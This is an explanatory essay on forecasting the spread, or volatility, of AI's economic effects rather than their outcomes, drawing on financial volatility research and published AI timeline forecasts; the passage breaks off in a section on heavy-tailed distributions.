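# Forecasting volatility rather than outcomes in predictions of AI's impact

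## What it means to forecast spread instead of outcomes

Volatility forecasting means predicting how far a quantity will move without predicting which way. Banks use it to estimate how much they could lose on a portfolio, because the size of price movements over the next few days is fairly predictable even when their direction is not. Weather services do something related when they give a range with a temperature forecast.

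Most forecasts about artificial intelligence predict a specific outcome, such as the year in which AI will match human experts or the percentage by which it will raise productivity or cut employment, and forecasters disagree widely. The philosopher Toby Ord compares two such forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work. The economist Juan Reyes (2026) observes in *Uncertainty* that optimists and pessimists about AI's economic effects both argue about the expected size of those effects and neglect the dispersion around it.

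An outcome forecast gives a single value or the probability of an event. Spread is a general term for how widely outcomes may fall around the central forecast. For some quantities, such as the result of a coin toss, a forecaster can predict the spread well but has no hope of predicting the outcome.

### A coin with calm and turbulent years

Suppose a quantity moves up or down once a year, with a fair coin deciding the direction. It moves by 1 in a calm year and by 5 in a turbulent year. Each year has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the year before, so calm and turbulent years tend to come in runs. Over a long period, half of the years are calm.

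Nobody can forecast the direction, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error is "no change" every year, and a century of records would not improve it. Diebold and Kilian's *Measuring Predictability* makes the general point that for pure noise with an average of zero, the best possible forecast is always zero, and the errors stay large even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. In the coin example, though, the forecaster knows a good deal about how large the error of "no change" will be. After a year with a move of 1, the next error will be 1 with probability 0.9, and after a move of 5, it will be 5 with probability 0.9.

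Changes of +1, −1, +5 and −5 over four years average to zero. Their variance is the average squared distance from that average, (1 + 1 + 25 + 25)/4 = 13. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.6, and is in the same units as the quantity. Volatility is the standard deviation of changes over a stated period, so the coin's yearly volatility is 1 in a calm year and 5 in a turbulent one. After a calm year, the next has a 0.9 chance of being calm and a 0.1 chance of being turbulent, so a forecaster should expect a variance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, which is a standard deviation of 1.8. After a turbulent year the two chances swap, giving a variance of 22.6 and a standard deviation of 4.8.

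A forecaster can also express spread as an interval, a pair of bounds with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If 16 of 20 outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, coverage is 80%, which matches the stated chance. Calibration is the same agreement for probabilities in general. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

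A forecast can have correct coverage and still be useless. Suppose someone gives the range from −3 to +3 every year as a 50% interval. Over a century the label is right, since the range contains every calm year and no turbulent one. But anybody who remembers last year's move knows that the chance of landing in the range this year is either 90% or 10%, depending on whether last year was calm. *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* (Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann, 1998) distinguishes unconditional coverage, which requires the stated probability to hold on average over the long run, from conditional coverage, which requires it to hold given everything known at the time of the forecast. To meet the second standard, an interval has to widen in volatile times and narrow in quiet ones.

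### Volatility, uncertainty, disagreement and movement

People use the word "uncertainty" for at least four different quantities, and they often measure one in order to say something about another.

The coin's volatility of 1 or 5 would be the same if nobody were forecasting. Individual uncertainty is the width of one forecaster's probability distribution, and it depends on what that person knows. After a calm year, a forecaster who watched it has a standard deviation of 1.8, while one who doesn't know what kind of year it was has a standard deviation of 3.6. A quantity can also swing widely without making anyone uncertain, as electricity demand does between night and early evening, because grid operators know the pattern.

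Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013) base their measure in *Measuring Uncertainty* on this last point. They take a large set of economic indicators, remove everything a well-informed forecaster could have predicted, and define uncertainty as the volatility of what remains. Earlier work by Nicholas Bloom had found 17 episodes in which stock market volatility rose far above its trend. The new measure reached or approached the same threshold in only 49 of the 618 months from 1960 to 2011, all of them in three deep recessions.

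Disagreement is the variance of central forecasts across forecasters. In the coin's world it is always zero, because every competent forecaster predicts "no change" in turbulent and calm years alike. Real forecasters do disagree, but they don't necessarily disagree more when they know less. *What are uncertainty shocks?* (Kozeniauskas, Orlik and Veldkamp, 2018) explains why with a model in which each person combines public figures with private information. If the private information becomes noisier, everyone knows less, but they also rely more on the public figures they share. Their forecasts move closer together, so uncertainty rises while disagreement falls. If instead the economy becomes more volatile, last year's public figures are a poorer guide, so people rely more on their private information, and uncertainty and disagreement rise together. The paper also compares eight American series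 of three types: uncertainty about the whole economy, differences between firms' results, and disagreement among professional forecasters. Correlations between series of different types averaged 0.32 and never exceeded 0.62, so inferring one type from another is quite risky.

Forecasts also move over time. The best forecast of the coin's level ten years from now is today's level, so the forecast shifts by 1 or 5 with each year's flip. For the probability of a single event, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define total belief movement as the sum of the squared changes between successive forecasts. Forecasts move only when new information arrives. A person guessing how many sweets a sealed jar contains may be very uncertain for years without revising the guess, and the number of sweets has no volatility.

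The arrival of powerful AI is more like the jar than the coin because it happens once. A forecaster can be unsure of its date, but a single date has no volatility. Ord's examples cover the other three quantities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has an 80% interval for AI at the level of top human experts that runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which illustrates individual uncertainty. The gap between Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Erdil's of 2045 shows disagreement, though some of it comes from different definitions of the milestone. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus shows movement, having shortened from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. To find volatility in the strict sense, one has to look at AI's effect on quantities that change every month or year, such as wages, output and share prices.

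Ord argues that when well-informed people persistently disagree, each of them should hold a broad distribution, because holding a narrow one means assuming that peers with different evidence are almost certainly wrong. This is an argument about what people ought to believe, so the amount of disagreement may not match how uncertain each forecaster actually is. Forecasters could disagree widely while each remained confident, or agree closely because they had all read the same few papers.

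### Why a yes/no question has no spread of its own

Many forecasts about AI answer yes/no questions: will a system pass this test by 2030, will a government pass that law. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p be the probability of yes. The average is then p. The outcome lies at a distance 1 − p from the average with probability p, and at a distance p with probability 1 − p, so the variance is

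p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The probability of a yes-or-no event determines its variance. A probability of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.25, and 0.9 gives 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin contrast this with a quantity such as next quarter's inflation, where the central forecast doesn't determine the variance and the forecaster has to state it separately.

Uncertainty about the probability of a yes-or-no event does not change the variance of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is either 20% or 60% and finds the two equally likely. The overall probability is 40%, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the same as for someone who is sure the chance is 40%. This uncertainty does affect how far the forecast will move when evidence arrives.

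The spread in how many events happen depends on how the events are related, as well as on the probability of each. If ten yes/no events each have a probability of one half, the expected number that happen is five. If the events are independent, the standard deviation of that number is 1.6. If they all depend on a single breakthrough, so that either none happens or all ten do, the standard deviation is 5. A planner who had only the ten separate probabilities, which are the same in both cases, would miss this difference.

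### Comparing forecasts in different units

The claim that people forecast spread "more reliably" than outcomes compares errors in different units. A forecast of growth that is off by half a point is not necessarily as good as a forecast of growth's volatility that is off by half a point. Diebold and Kilian address this by comparing ratios of losses instead of losses. Skill here means one minus the ratio of the forecast's average loss to that of a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

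The natural baseline forecast is no change for the outcome and the long-run average for the spread. In the coin example, the best outcome forecast is the baseline itself, so skill is zero. For the size of the move, the baseline forecast is 3, which is always wrong by 2 and so has an average squared error of 4. The informed forecast is 1.4 after a calm year and 4.6 after a turbulent one. It is wrong by 0.4 nine times in ten and by 3.6 one time in ten, so its average squared error is 1.44. Its skill is 1 − 1.44/4 = 0.64.

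These figures depend on the baselines. Diebold and Kilian's measure compares a short-range forecast with a long-range forecast of the same quantity. Forecasts of the coin's level have an average squared error of 13 at one year and 520 at forty, so by that measure the level is 97.5% predictable, even though nobody can beat a forecast of "no change." The no-change baseline can also mislead when a quantity has a trend. If something climbs by about ten every year, anyone who extends the line will easily beat that baseline, and outcome forecasts will look very good.

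A measure of loss should also give forecasters no reason to misstate what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest distribution. For intervals they recommend the interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, present in the form where lower is better. For an interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome y,

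score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

Wide intervals cost their width. Narrow ones risk the penalty, which is steeper the more coverage the forecaster has claimed.

For 80% intervals, α is 0.2 and the penalty multiplier for misses is 10. After a calm year, a forecaster of the coin gives −1 to +1. If the next year is also calm, the score is the width, 2. If it is turbulent, the outcome falls 4 outside the interval and the score is 2 + 40 = 42. The expected score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 42 = 6, compared with 10 for an interval of −5 to +5, which always contains the outcome, and 14 for setting both bounds at zero. After a turbulent year, the best interval is −5 to +5, which scores 10. (The coin can produce only four values, so these intervals contain the outcome more often than 80% of the time.) The forecaster who adapts therefore averages 8, against 10 for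 the best constant interval, and has a skill of 0.2. The same knowledge gave a skill of 0.64 under squared error. Both figures are correct, but they use different losses, so neither means much unless the loss is stated.

Gneiting and Raftery simulated a richer version of this contest, with 100,000 forecasts of a series whose spread depends on its current value. They compared three rules for a 95% interval. The first used the true spread at each moment, and the second kept the interval constant. The third had the smallest average width that still achieved 95% coverage, which required shrinking the interval to a single point when the variance was greatest.

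| Rule for the interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True spread at each moment | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Constant | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage does not distinguish the three rules, and width alone would favour the perverse one. The honest rule has the best interval score, with a skill of 0.41 relative to the constant interval.

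Interval scores are in the units of the target, so *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI systems that make forecasts, ranks the systems within each question and never averages raw scores across questions. Skill scores remove the units by taking a ratio, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the ratio is generally not proper even when the underlying score is. For yes/no forecasts, the incentive to misstate one's beliefs fades as the number of forecasts grows, but this helps little in a field with few resolved questions. Proper scores can also disagree about extreme outcomes. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. When the outcome is 190, the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what happened, favours the wider forecast. A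 weighted average of interval scores favours the narrower one because it was closer to the outcome. The choice between the two scores depends on how much a large miss matters to the person using the forecast.

### Five premises

The case for forecasting the spread of AI's effects, in preference to the effects themselves, needs all of the following to be true.

1. Spread varies. If the coin had only one kind of year, its long-run average would be the best forecast of spread and nobody could show any skill. Reyes has some evidence of variation for AI in an index of the share of news articles that discuss AI, the economy and uncertainty together. It rose around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and around that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and it is only weakly correlated with stock market volatility. It counts what journalists write, however, and that may drift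 away from how widely the outcomes could really fall.

2. Forecasters can foresee the variation. The coin allows this because its years come in runs, and even so the skill of 0.64 at one year ahead falls to 0.11 at five years and 0.01 at ten. Christoffersen and colleagues tested for runs in the Dow Jones Composite index from 1974 to 1998 by checking whether the misses of a constant interval came in clusters. They did at horizons of up to a week, and beyond three weeks there was no sign of it. Other kinds of spread last longer: after a shock, Jurado and colleagues' measure of economic uncertainty takes 53 months to fall halfway back, against 4 for stock market volatility. Since many questions about AI look years ahead, a great deal depends on which of these it resembles. Reyes expects persistence, because each technical advance tends to raise new questions before it has settled the old ones.

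3. Spread is more foreseeable than the outcome. This is the comparison of skills, and it can come out either way. It holds for the coin because the direction is pure chance. It may well fail for steadily improving quantities, where a straight line already does well and the size of the departures from it is the harder thing to guess.

4. AI's effects resemble the cases where all this holds. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City have made one attempt to treat AI in this way. Muñoz Henao and Sly (2026), in *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, take no position on where employment or productivity will end up. They calculate instead that growth in the production of AI raised the volatility of US output by 2.8% between 2019 and 2024, since the sectors involved nearly doubled in size relative to the economy and have historically been more than three times as volatile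 as the median sector. The increase is relative: a standard deviation of 2 percentage points would become about 2.06. It also rests on the assumption that these sectors will go on behaving as they did before, which is a good deal to ask of a technology that many expect to be without precedent.

5. Knowing the spread changes decisions. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Reyes adds that spread has effects of its own. In his estimates an unexpected rise in AI uncertainty lowers US hourly earnings by about 0.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%, while employment hardly moves; the error bands are 68% ones, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Ord's argument, it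 should be said, needs only a distribution that is broad today. A planner gains something further from a forecast that the distribution will widen or narrow only if the plan can change in time to use it.

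## Why the size of a price movement is more predictable than its direction

Financial markets offer the best evidence that people can forecast the spread of outcomes well while forecasting the outcomes themselves badly. The direction of the next move in a share price or exchange rate is close to random, but moves of similar size tend to cluster together. Different mechanisms make the direction hard to forecast and the size easier. Either mechanism could exist without the other, so the effects of AI might show only one of the two.

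### Competition and clustering

Competition among traders makes direction hard to forecast. Suppose traders learned that a share priced at $100 today would be worth $105 tomorrow. They would buy until the price was near $105, so the predictable rise would happen today, leaving only the response to fresh news for tomorrow. Merton (1980) states in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* that nothing known in advance should predict the gap between the return investors expected and the return they got. The expected return is a reward for bearing risk, and over a single day it is tiny compared with the price movement.

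Economists still disagree about whether stock returns are at all predictable. According to *Stock volatility predictability in bull and bear markets* (2020), Welch and Goyal showed in 2008 that forecasts of stock returns fail out of sample, meaning on data not used to fit them. Several later studies found some predictability, mostly in recessions and falling markets.

Predicting the size of a price movement doesn't give traders a similar opportunity. Someone who knows that a share will move by 5% tomorrow, but not which way, has no reason to expect a profit from buying or selling it. They could buy options, contracts that pay off if the price moves far enough, and that would push up the price of options. Cautious shareholders might also sell, which would lower the share price today. Neither trade would make tomorrow's movement smaller.

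Volatility is predictable because it clusters, meaning that large price movements tend to follow other large ones, whether up or down. Competition explains why this predictability can persist in a market, but not why it exists. Benoit Mandelbrot described clustering in 1963 and Eugene Fama in 1965, and economists have since found it in shares, bonds and currencies.

Neither mechanism necessarily operates outside financial markets. Trading doesn't remove trends in wages or in the share of firms that use AI, so their direction may be quite predictable. Large changes in these quantities also need not cluster in time.

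### How a shock fades

Let r be the return on a given day, meaning the percentage change in a price. The standard way to describe clustering splits the return into two factors:

r(t) = σ(t) × z(t).

Here z is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of one, drawn independently each day, and σ is that day's volatility, which depends only on what happened before. Because σ only scales the noise, the sign of the return comes from z. As with the coin, the best forecast of the return is always zero, but the best forecast of the squared return is σ², which changes from day to day.

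A forecaster then needs a rule for how σ² changes. The most popular is GARCH(1,1), which the economist Tim Bollerslev proposed in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982. The letters stand for "generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity", and the last of those words means changing variance. The rule is

σ²(t) = ω + α r²(t−1) + β σ²(t−1).

Today's variance is a constant, plus a fraction of yesterday's squared return, plus a fraction of yesterday's variance. Squaring removes the sign, so a 2% fall raises the forecast as much as a 2% rise.

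Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, fitted this rule to daily changes in the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar from October 1987 to September 1992. They estimated ω = 0.022, α = 0.068 and β = 0.898. Since the expected squared return equals the variance, a day with variance σ² is followed by a day with expected variance ω + (α + β)σ². The long-run average variance is therefore ω/(1 − α − β) = 0.022/0.034 = 0.65, or a daily volatility of 0.80%. On average, any gap between the current variance and 0.65 shrinks each day to 0.068 + 0.898 = 0.966 of its previous size.

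Suppose the variance is at its long-run level and the mark then moves by 3% in a day. The next day's variance is 0.022 + 0.068 × 9 + 0.898 × 0.65 = 1.22, which is a volatility of 1.10%. This variance is 0.57 above the long-run level. After k more days the expected excess is 0.57 × 0.966^k, which halves after ln 0.5/ln 0.966 = 20 trading days, or about a month. After 60 days an eighth of the excess is left, and volatility has fallen to 0.85%.

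Small changes in the estimates make a large difference to the half-life. For the Japanese yen, Andersen and Bollerslev's estimates add up to 0.948 instead of 0.966, which shortens the half-life to 13 days. A sum of 0.98 would lengthen it to 34 days. Five years of daily data don't give a precise enough estimate of the sum to distinguish a shock that lasts three weeks from one that lasts six.

### How often or how long

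Competition makes direction hard to forecast, but Merton found another reason, which would apply even if nobody were trading. Average returns are much harder to estimate from past prices than volatility is, because the two depend on different features of the price record.

If a price's average return and volatility never change, the average can be estimated from a record of T years. Logarithmic returns over successive periods add up, so the estimated yearly average is the total change in the log price divided by T, and the prices in between cancel out. An analyst who has read the price every minute for 25 years therefore knows no more about the average than one who read it only on the first and last days. The typical error of the estimate depends only on the yearly volatility σ and the length of the record, and equals σ/√T.

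Squared price changes don't cancel. A price that rises 1% and then falls 1% has almost no net change, but it has still moved 1% twice. Each extra observation therefore adds information about the volatility, σ. Merton shows that with n observations, the variance of the estimated σ² is about 2σ⁴/n, so the typical error in σ is about σ/√(2n).

With a constant volatility of 16% a year and a record of 25 years, the errors in percentage points are:

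| How often the analyst reads prices | Observations | Typical error in the average return | Typical error in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Monthly | 300 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Daily | 6,300 | 3.2 | 0.14 |

If the true average return were 7% a year, a 25-year record could easily show an average anywhere from 1% to 13%. Reducing the typical error to one percentage point would take 256 years of prices. Daily prices, however, let us estimate volatility to within a fraction of a point. These estimates are about 16 times as precise as those from yearly prices. Merton gives a figure of about 19 because he counts calendar days instead of trading days.

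Volatility and the average return both change over time, which makes the sampling advantage more valuable. An analyst can estimate this month's volatility from this month's daily prices, before it has changed much, but those prices are too little data to estimate this month's average return. In Merton's calculations for the US stock market from 1926 to 1978, annualised volatility over thirteen successive four-year periods ranged from 11% in 1962–66 to 46% in 1930–34, too wide a range for measurement error to explain. Merton also estimated the expected return using three theories of how it responds to risk. The estimates of the average reward for holding shares instead of Treasury bills were 8.3%, 10.4% and 12.0% a year, and Merton thought it unlikely that the record of returns could rule out any of them.

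Sampling prices more often improves estimates of variance only up to a point. Merton points out that a closing price may come from a trade made an hour before the close. The missing hour distorts the variance by 0.6% over a week, but by 16.7% over a six-hour trading day. The problem is worse for an index of many shares because some of its prices are always stale, so daily figures understate the market's volatility.

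Outside finance, analysts are often limited by how few readings they have. When a statistical office publishes a figure once a year, only the top row of the table applies.

### A noisy yardstick

By the mid-1990s, economists had found that GARCH models fitted past data very well, yet their forecasts seemed nearly worthless when checked against what happened next. Andersen and Bollerslev reproduced the problem with their models of the mark and the yen, fitted on data up to September 1992. They forecast the variance one day ahead for each of the 260 weekdays of the following year and compared the forecasts with each day's squared return. The R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the forecasts account for, was 0.047 for the mark and 0.026 for the yen. Other studies had reported similar figures for shares and bonds, and some economists had concluded that the models were of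 little practical use.

The squared return is a poor measure of the day's volatility, however. It equals σ² times z², and z² varies widely from day to day. With normally distributed noise, a price with 1% daily volatility will end within 0.1% of where it started on about one day in twelve, and more than 2% away on about one day in twenty-two. Even a forecaster who knew σ exactly would be far off in predicting the squared return on most days.

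Andersen and Bollerslev worked out how a perfect forecaster would score. If GARCH(1,1) is exactly right and the forecaster knows its parameters, the expected R-squared against daily squared returns is

α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ).

If a GARCH(1,1) model is correct, its forecasts should explain squared daily returns with an R² of about 0.06 for the mark and 0.10 for the yen. With normal noise, this R² cannot exceed one third, whatever the parameters. The low scores in the literature were therefore about what a correct model would have produced.

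The remedy follows from Merton's result. A day contains 288 five-minute intervals, and adding up the squared returns over all of them gives a much better measure of that day's variance. Economists call the result realised volatility (strictly, the square root of the sum). In simulations based on the mark, Andersen and Bollerslev found that the measurement error of a single squared daily return was about seven times the variation in true volatility that it was supposed to capture. With five-minute returns it was under 2.5% of that variation. They then scored the same forecasts for the same days again, using finer and finer returns to measure the outcome:

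| Returns used to measure each day's variance | R-squared, mark | R-squared, yen |
|---|---|---|
| One daily return | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Three eight-hour returns | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| 24 hourly returns | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| 288 five-minute returns | 0.479 | 0.392 |

The rows differ only in the measure of volatility used to score the forecasts. In the simulations, a correct GARCH model scored 0.495 even with perfect measurement, so the forecasts for the mark were nearly as good as that kind of model can produce. The yen forecasts scored lower partly because of a few sudden jumps. Without the two most volatile days of the year, their score rises from 0.392 to 0.456.

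This evidence covers two currencies over one year, and one of the two economists had invented the model. But others have confirmed the main point with the same kind of data. *A Comparison of Volatility Models* (Hansen and Lunde, 2001) used intraday returns to compare 330 models. For the mark, the best of them did not forecast significantly better than GARCH(1,1). The original ARCH model, in a version that uses only the previous day's return, did clearly worse, so GARCH's skill comes from letting the effect of past shocks fade slowly.

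Anyone who scores a forecast of spread against single outcomes faces the same problem, and should work out what a perfect forecaster would have scored before concluding that the spread is unpredictable. Andersen and Bollerslev note that finer data do not improve measurement of the average return. R-squared measures how closely forecasts move with outcomes but ignores bias, so forecasts that are always twice too high can still score well. For that reason, the 2020 study of bull and bear markets measured accuracy as a proportional reduction in squared error, much like the skill scores used for the coin.

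### How far ahead

All those scores are for forecasts one day ahead. A month ahead they should be much lower, even if GARCH is right. The expected gap between the variance and its long-run level halves every 20 trading days, or about a month. The share of variation that a forecast explains is proportional to the square of that gap, so it falls to a quarter over the same period. A score of about 0.5 for tomorrow becomes about 0.12 a month later and 0.03 two months later.

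This arithmetic assumes the GARCH model is correct, and GARCH implies some forecastability at every horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold (1998), in *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, used a test that assumes no model. They looked for clusters of misses, meaning returns that fall outside a constant interval, as Christoffersen and colleagues did with the Dow Jones index. One measure of clustering is the chance that a return lands inside the interval when the previous one did, minus the chance when the previous one missed. The difference is zero if volatility is unpredictable. They generally found clustering in US, British, German and Japanese shares, bonds and currencies for returns over fewer than ten trading days, but it had mostly disappeared for longer ones. Christoffersen and colleagues, drawing on all these markets, put the limit of forecastability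 at ten to fifteen trading days.

The finding undermines a common shortcut in banking, where risk managers multiply one-day volatility by √h to estimate volatility over h days. The rule is correct if volatility is constant, but otherwise it treats today's turbulence as permanent. After the 3% move in the mark, one-day volatility was 1.10%, which scales to 10.5% over 90 days. If the shock fades as GARCH implies, the 90-day figure is 8.6%, compared with 7.6% in normal times. Christoffersen and colleagues stress that scaling is right on average but gives estimates that are too high after turbulent days and too low after calm ones. For long horizons, they recommend spending less effort on volatility and more on the probability of extreme losses.

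Later work found that volatility can be forecast further ahead. The forecasts in *Information Content of Volatility Forecasts at Medium-term Horizons* beat the assumption of constant variance up to 30 trading days ahead for a Toronto share index, the mark and the yen. The 2020 study covers 31 large American companies from 1998 to 2016, with realised volatility calculated from five-minute prices. It forecasts each future week's volatility separately, so accurate forecasts for the first few weeks can't hide poor ones for later weeks. Volatility was forecastable 10 to 14 weeks ahead when the stock market was rising and 25 to 35 weeks ahead when it was falling.

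There are two reasons to discount the longest of these figures. The study pools the companies into one test, and rejecting its null hypothesis shows only that volatility was forecastable for at least one of them. It also sorts the months into rising and falling markets in hindsight, based on past highs and lows. One of its rules compares each date with the eight months on either side, but a forecaster at the time would not have had data for the later eight.

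The ten-to-fifteen-day limit is also open to doubt. Christoffersen and colleagues had 6,327 daily returns on the Dow, enough for only 316 separate periods of 20 days. If about 5% of those periods fall outside the interval, the test has to detect clusters among some 16 misses, and it could easily miss weak clustering. Studies that measure volatility more precisely tend to find longer horizons, and the safest estimate for shares is between several weeks and a few months.

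Beyond that point a forecaster can still use the long-run average, though it can be wrong for a long time. By Merton's figures, the US stock market had a volatility of 27.9% from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978. An investor who set forecast intervals in 1946 using the previous twenty years' volatility would have made them about twice as wide as necessary for the period until 1978.

### Simple models and flexible ones

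Since the 1990s, forecasters have gained far better data and far more flexible methods. *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2025), a Federal Reserve study revised in August 2026, compares how well the methods forecast realised volatility. It covers the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2006 onwards and 40 individual companies over 2015–2025, with forecasts one, five and 22 trading days ahead.

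The usual benchmark is the HAR model, which predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Kilic compared it with several related models and with machine-learning models. Markov-switching HAR assumes that the market is always in one of two hidden states and estimates the probability of each. In ARFIMA, a long-memory model, the influence of a shock fades more slowly than in GARCH, where it shrinks by a constant percentage each day. The machine-learning models were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and four kinds of neural network.

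Markov-switching HAR did best at one day and ARFIMA generally did best at 22 days, with the five-day results in between. The machine-learning models sometimes beat plain HAR, but they did not systematically beat the best of the older models. Refitting more often did not change the broad ranking, and neither did adding predictors such as measures of economic uncertainty, investor sentiment and geopolitical risk. Most of what forecasters know about the coming month's volatility seems to come from recent volatility, and a model does well if it correctly describes how the influence of past volatility fades.

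A ranking of models can't show how much forecastability is left after a month, because it only shows which model has the smallest errors, and even that model may be poor.

### What option prices add

Option prices can reflect an election or a court ruling due next week, which past prices do not, because option traders know when these events will happen. If a share now trades at $100, an option to buy it at $110 within a month is worth little if the share barely moves and much more if it swings widely. In the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, the share's volatility is the only input that nobody can observe. An analyst can therefore start with the option's market price and solve for the volatility that would justify it, which is called implied volatility.

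The best-known example is the VIX, which the Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates from the prices of options on the S&P 500. It expresses the implied volatility over the next month as a yearly percentage, so a VIX of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 20/√12, or 5.8%, for the month. Its highest close up to late 2022 was 82.69, on March 16, 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24% for the month.

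Implied volatility is usually higher than the volatility that follows because options work as insurance. Volatility tends to jump when share prices crash, so a contract that pays out in turbulent times pays when its owner most needs the money, and sellers charge extra for it. Economists call this extra charge the variance risk premium. Estimating volatility directly from option prices therefore usually gives too high a figure, just as estimating the frequency of house fires from the cost of fire insurance would.

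Hu and Jacobs's *Expected and Realized Returns on Volatility* shows what the insurance costs, using 219 monthly futures contracts on the VIX, which let a buyer fix today the price of the index on a later date. Between 2004 and 2022, an investor who bought each contract a month before it expired lost 3.7% a month on average, but gained 120% in September 2008 and 354% in March 2020. These contracts pay according to the VIX itself and not the volatility that follows, so their returns measure the premium indirectly, but they resemble the returns on an insurance policy, with steady small losses and rare, very large gains.

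Subtracting a fixed amount from implied volatility doesn't remove the premium, because the premium changes in size. Hu and Jacobs found that after a rise in volatility, buyers of the futures could expect to lose even more. The premium also depends on the horizon. Contracts with five months to run lost only 0.4% over the next month. A range for an AI company's share price derived from its options has the same problem, and will tend to be too wide in ordinary times.

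### From size back to direction

A forecast of volatility does say something about direction, as long as the average return isn't zero. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that if volatility is predictable, the sign of the return must be too. Write the return as μ + σz, where μ is the expected return and z is normal noise. The return is positive whenever z is greater than −μ/σ, so

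probability of a rise = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When volatility is low, the upward drift stands out from the noise and a rise is more likely. When volatility is high, the noise drowns the drift and the odds approach evens. With an expected return of 8% a year, the chance of a rise is:

| Yearly volatility | Over a day | Over a month | Over a year |
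|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.0% | 59.1% | 78.8% |
| 16% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| 32% | 50.6% | 52.9% | 59.9% |

Over a day, the chance of a rise hardly depends on volatility. Over a year it depends strongly on volatility, but by then volatility forecasts have lost most of their skill. Any gain in predicting direction comes at horizons in between, and it is small. Suppose half of all months have a volatility of 10% and half have 32%, and a forecaster always knows which is coming. The forecaster gives a rise a 59% chance in calm months and a 53% chance in turbulent ones. Compared with forecasting 56% every month, this has a skill of 0.004 under squared error. If the forecaster only has to say "up" or "down", knowing the volatility doesn't help, because "up" is the better answer every month.

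Even this small gain depends on the expected return staying the same when volatility changes, which is one of three theories Merton tried. Under another, investors demand a return in proportion to volatility, so μ/σ never changes and volatility doesn't help predict direction. Under the third, they demand a return in proportion to the variance, so a rise becomes more likely when volatility is high. Merton could not tell these theories apart with 52 years of returns, because that requires a good estimate of the average return.

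## Slow data, rare events and heavy tails

The advantage Merton found in frequent sampling disappears when data arrive slowly. Statistical offices publish GDP once a quarter, and most records of technology costs have one figure a year. A forecaster estimating how widely growth, employment or costs may swing has a few dozen numbers, and sometimes only ten.

### The arithmetic of ten observations

If a forecaster estimates a variance from n independent, normally distributed observations, the typical error is √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance. With ten observations, that is √(2/9), or 47%. The error in the standard deviation is about half as large, 24%, because a small percentage change in a number changes its square by about twice that percentage.

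Suppose an economy grew by an average of 2% a year over the past ten years, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.4 to 3.7 points, so a forecast range based on the upper end would be more than twice as wide as one based on the lower end. To reduce the standard error of the variance estimate to 10% of the variance, the forecaster would need 201 years of data.

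The average also has a typical error of 2/√10 = 0.63 points, or 32% of the estimate, against 24% for the standard deviation. The standard deviation is still slightly easier to estimate than the average, but its error is much larger than the error of under 1% from 25 years of daily share prices. If growth had averaged 4% with the same standard deviation, the average would have the smaller percentage error.

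### When rare extremes dominate

The 47% figure assumes a normal distribution. Many quantities instead have a power-law tail, where for large x the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower value of α, the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 3, doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it to 1/8. With a normal distribution, going from two standard deviations to four cuts the chance to about 1/700.

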